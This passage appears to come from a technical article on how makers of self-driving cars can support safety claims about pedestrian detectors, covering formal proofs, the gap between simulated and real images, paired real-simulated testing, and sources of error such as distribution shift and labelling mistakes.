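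A proof can also cover what happens when the detector controls the brakes. Such a closed-loop proof covers every sequence of images the model allows, including how one error changes the images that follow, which tests on separate images don't show. But the proof applies to a real drive only if the model covers every frame. A ten-second drive at 20 frames a second has 200 frames, so if the model fails to cover 0.03% of frames, up to 6% of these drives could contain an uncovered one. Engineers could get a lower limit by sampling whole drives instead of frames. If the model covered every frame in 10,000 independent drives by the verified car, the limit would be 0.03% of drives.

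Peper and colleagues bound the modelled system's chance of failure by β, and the chance that the real system lies outside the model by γ. The real system's chance of failure is therefore at most β + γ. If β is 0.1% and γ is 5%, that bound is 5.1%, and even a proof that the modelled system never fails would lower it only to 5%.

The third benefit is protection in rare cases. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a directed search revealed failures in a commercial driving planner when random simulation did not. Failures found in simulation can also occur in the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a team that searched a video world model for unsafe robot behaviour and then reproduced what it found on the real robot.

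Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a white coat in front of a low sun. A random sample of 10,000 pedestrians will probably include none like this, and a directed search may not find the scene either. If the model covers the scene, the proof still rules out the car missing the pedestrian there. It would continue to do so if the car moved to a town where low sun was common, but the average miss rate from the old town might no longer apply.

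### The distance between real and simulated images

Many detectors are too large to verify, so the maker may have only a miss rate measured in simulation. A standard result relates it to the real one:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + TV(P, Q).

Here P is the distribution of real pedestrian images and Q is the distribution of simulated ones. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images. The images on which the detector fails are one such set, so their probabilities under P and Q can't differ by more than TV. If the simulated miss rate is 1% and the distance is 0.02, the real miss rate is at most 3%. This assumes the labels are right. The version in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, adds a term for how often the simulated and real labels disagree.

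For a verified detector, the simulated miss rate is zero, so the limit equals the distance. That is usually a worse limit than u, because the distance also counts differences in frequency. If children make up 10% of real pedestrians and 20% of simulated ones, the distance is at least 0.1, even if the detector finds every child. With a proof, the maker doesn't have to match how often each kind of pedestrian appears, as long as the model can produce all of them.

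The more serious problem is that nobody can estimate this distance at the level of individual images. Suppose there were only 10,000 possible images, all equally common, and the simulator matched reality perfectly. If engineers compared 10,000 real images with 10,000 simulated ones, the measured distance would be about 0.52, although the true distance is zero, because many images would appear in only one sample by chance. Even the tiny runway pictures have about 10³⁰⁸ possible values, so two samples of camera images would almost never share an image, and the measured distance would be 1.

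Engineers could instead train a classifier to distinguish real images from simulated ones. If it is right 90% of the time on an equal mixture, the distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. But if it does no better than guessing, a stronger classifier might still tell the images apart. So this method can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small, which is what the maker needs to show.

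The true total variation distance may be close to 1, because a noisy camera will almost never record an image that exactly matches one the generator can produce. The coverage condition allows for this with its tolerance ε, but total variation has no such tolerance.

*A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* uses a distance that depends on the classifiers under consideration. Engineers can estimate this distance from a finite number of unlabelled images, which makes it more practical, but they can't tell from those images that the simulator has labelled a person in a robot suit as a stack of boxes.

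Engineers can also assume a limit on the difference instead of measuring it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) first derives limits on a robot's failure probability by assuming that the simulator is exactly right, then extends them to allow for a difference. Chen and Weng point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) that the result is valid only if the assumed difference is correct, and that a cautious assumption loosens the limit on failure probability.

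### How paired tests save real ones

Correcting simulated results with paired tests avoids the need to compare whole distributions of images. In Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, the correction gives the simulated results a weight that depends on how well they predict the real ones. With n pairs, k extra simulated tests and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

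where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If k is much larger than n, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ². For ρ = 0.9, this factor is 0.19, so the maker needs about a fifth as many real tests. For ρ = 0.5, it still needs three-quarters of them.

Luo and colleagues tested this on real drives through intersections, estimating how close a car came to other vehicles. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, *prediction-powered inference*, to a robot arm that picks up toys. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pairs with a neural network that predicts real results from other data, such as tests in another country.

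| Test | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val*, cars at intersections | 0.995 | 138 real drives did the work of 807 |
| *Sim2Val*, four-legged robot | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues, robot trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues, robot trained on several tasks | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues, same robot, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |
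| *X4Val*, driving software moved from the US to Germany | No pairs | 15–20% lower variance |
| *X4Val*, new version of driving software | 0.83 | 38.4% lower variance |

The last result is an estimate of performance in a detailed simulation, which stood in for reality.

The formula suggests that a correlation of 0.72 could have saved Badithela and colleagues nearly half of their real trials. They saved less, partly because their method guarantees its margin of error even with few trials. They warn that the margins in *Sim2Val* lack this guarantee. In a test where one simulator setting stood in for reality, those margins could become less reliable as simulated trials were added.

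Learning to correct a poor simulator also uses real tests. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a correction, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would then be equivalent to 200 real tests. Including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, so the correction saves only five real tests.

The sixfold saving at intersections came from a simulator that reconstructed the same drives, and it applied to a distance in metres. A missed pedestrian is a yes-or-no result, which is harder to predict. When misses are rare,

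ρ² ≈ (share of real misses that the simulator reproduces) × (share of simulated misses that also happen in reality).

If both shares are a half, ρ² is 0.25 and simulation saves at most a quarter of the real tests. A simulator that includes no wheelchair users can't reproduce any case where the detector misses one.

This method also doesn't combine well with a proof. A verified detector never misses anyone in simulation, so its simulated result is always the same and can't predict which real pedestrians it will miss. The maker could use pairs to estimate something that varies, such as the distance at which the car stops, but would have to estimate the miss rate from the real tests alone.

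Chen and Weng's method doesn't need pairs. For every possible failure rate μ, it uses an imaginary gambler who bets against μ before each real test, based on predictions from a bank of simulators. If μ is the true rate, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the gambler reaches that amount, the method rules μ out. Inaccurate simulators lead to poor bets, which widen the final range of rates but don't make it invalid. The ranges were on average about 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, but only about 10% narrower with ten or fewer real tests.

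When a detector has passed every real test, even perfect bets can't improve on the 3/n rule. The largest stake the rules allow multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) with each pass. To reach 20 times the starting money after n tests, (1 − μ)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives the 3/n rule. No method that stays valid with a bad simulator can do better, because a detector with a miss rate slightly below 3/n would pass all n tests more than 5% of the time.

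*When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that developers who report simulated results state whether they ran any paired real trials, and how many. For rare misses, they should also report how many of the real failures the simulator reproduced.

### What could make these numbers wrong

All these calculations need independent, randomly chosen tests. If 10,000 video frames show only 100 people, the sample is closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that engineers also tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes, which can bias the estimate. Badithela and colleagues couldn't find a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took their extra simulated objects from another one. Their guarantee assumes that both collections represent the same range of objects.

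The conditions on the street must also stay the same for the limit to hold. Suppose a maker has a limit of 0.03% on the miss rate in one district and extends the service to the streets around a hospital. If no kind of pedestrian is more than ten times as common there as in the first district, the miss rate is at most 0.3%. If the new district has a kind of pedestrian that never appeared in the old one, the old limit alone doesn't bound the miss rate there.

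Engineers sometimes reweight old results to match a changed mix of scenes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this doesn't work when the old data don't cover the new conditions, which is typical when data have as many variables as images do. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that reweighting training data can greatly improve learning on one task and badly harm it on another, even when the available data can't distinguish the tasks. A new camera or a software update can also invalidate old results, so the maker needs new tests after such changes.

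Finally, someone has to know which images contain pedestrians. If the people labelling the images overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the detector could miss all of those pedestrians without failing a test. The limit then rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, and collecting more images can't bring it below 0.1%. A second labeller helps only if the two make different mistakes, and both might overlook someone in a full-body costume. Engineers can avoid labelling errors by placing people in staged scenes, but those people aren't a random sample of pedestrians.

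The table compares the four ways of using a model to support a safety claim:

| Kind of model | What the maker can show | What the maker assumes | How engineers check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated: the simulator is the specification | The detector finds every pedestrian the simulator can draw | Nothing further for compliance, but coverage and correct labelling for safety | Compare the model with random street images and let outsiders inspect its list of road users |
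| Conservative: the model allows more than can happen | The car stays safe whichever allowed value the detector reports | Every real report lies inside the allowed set, so the detector never misses a pedestrian in a way the set excludes | Compare reports with independently measured positions, and repeat after any change |
| Partial: the claim covers only part of the requirement | For example, the car stops for any stationary object above a stated height | The sensors work, the road is flat and the object reflects enough laser light | Test objects of known size and material, and monitor the conditions while driving |
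| Empirically validated: real tests support the model | An estimated real miss rate with a margin of error | Independent tests, unchanged conditions and reliable labels | Draw fresh random samples, use separate labellers and keep testing after release |
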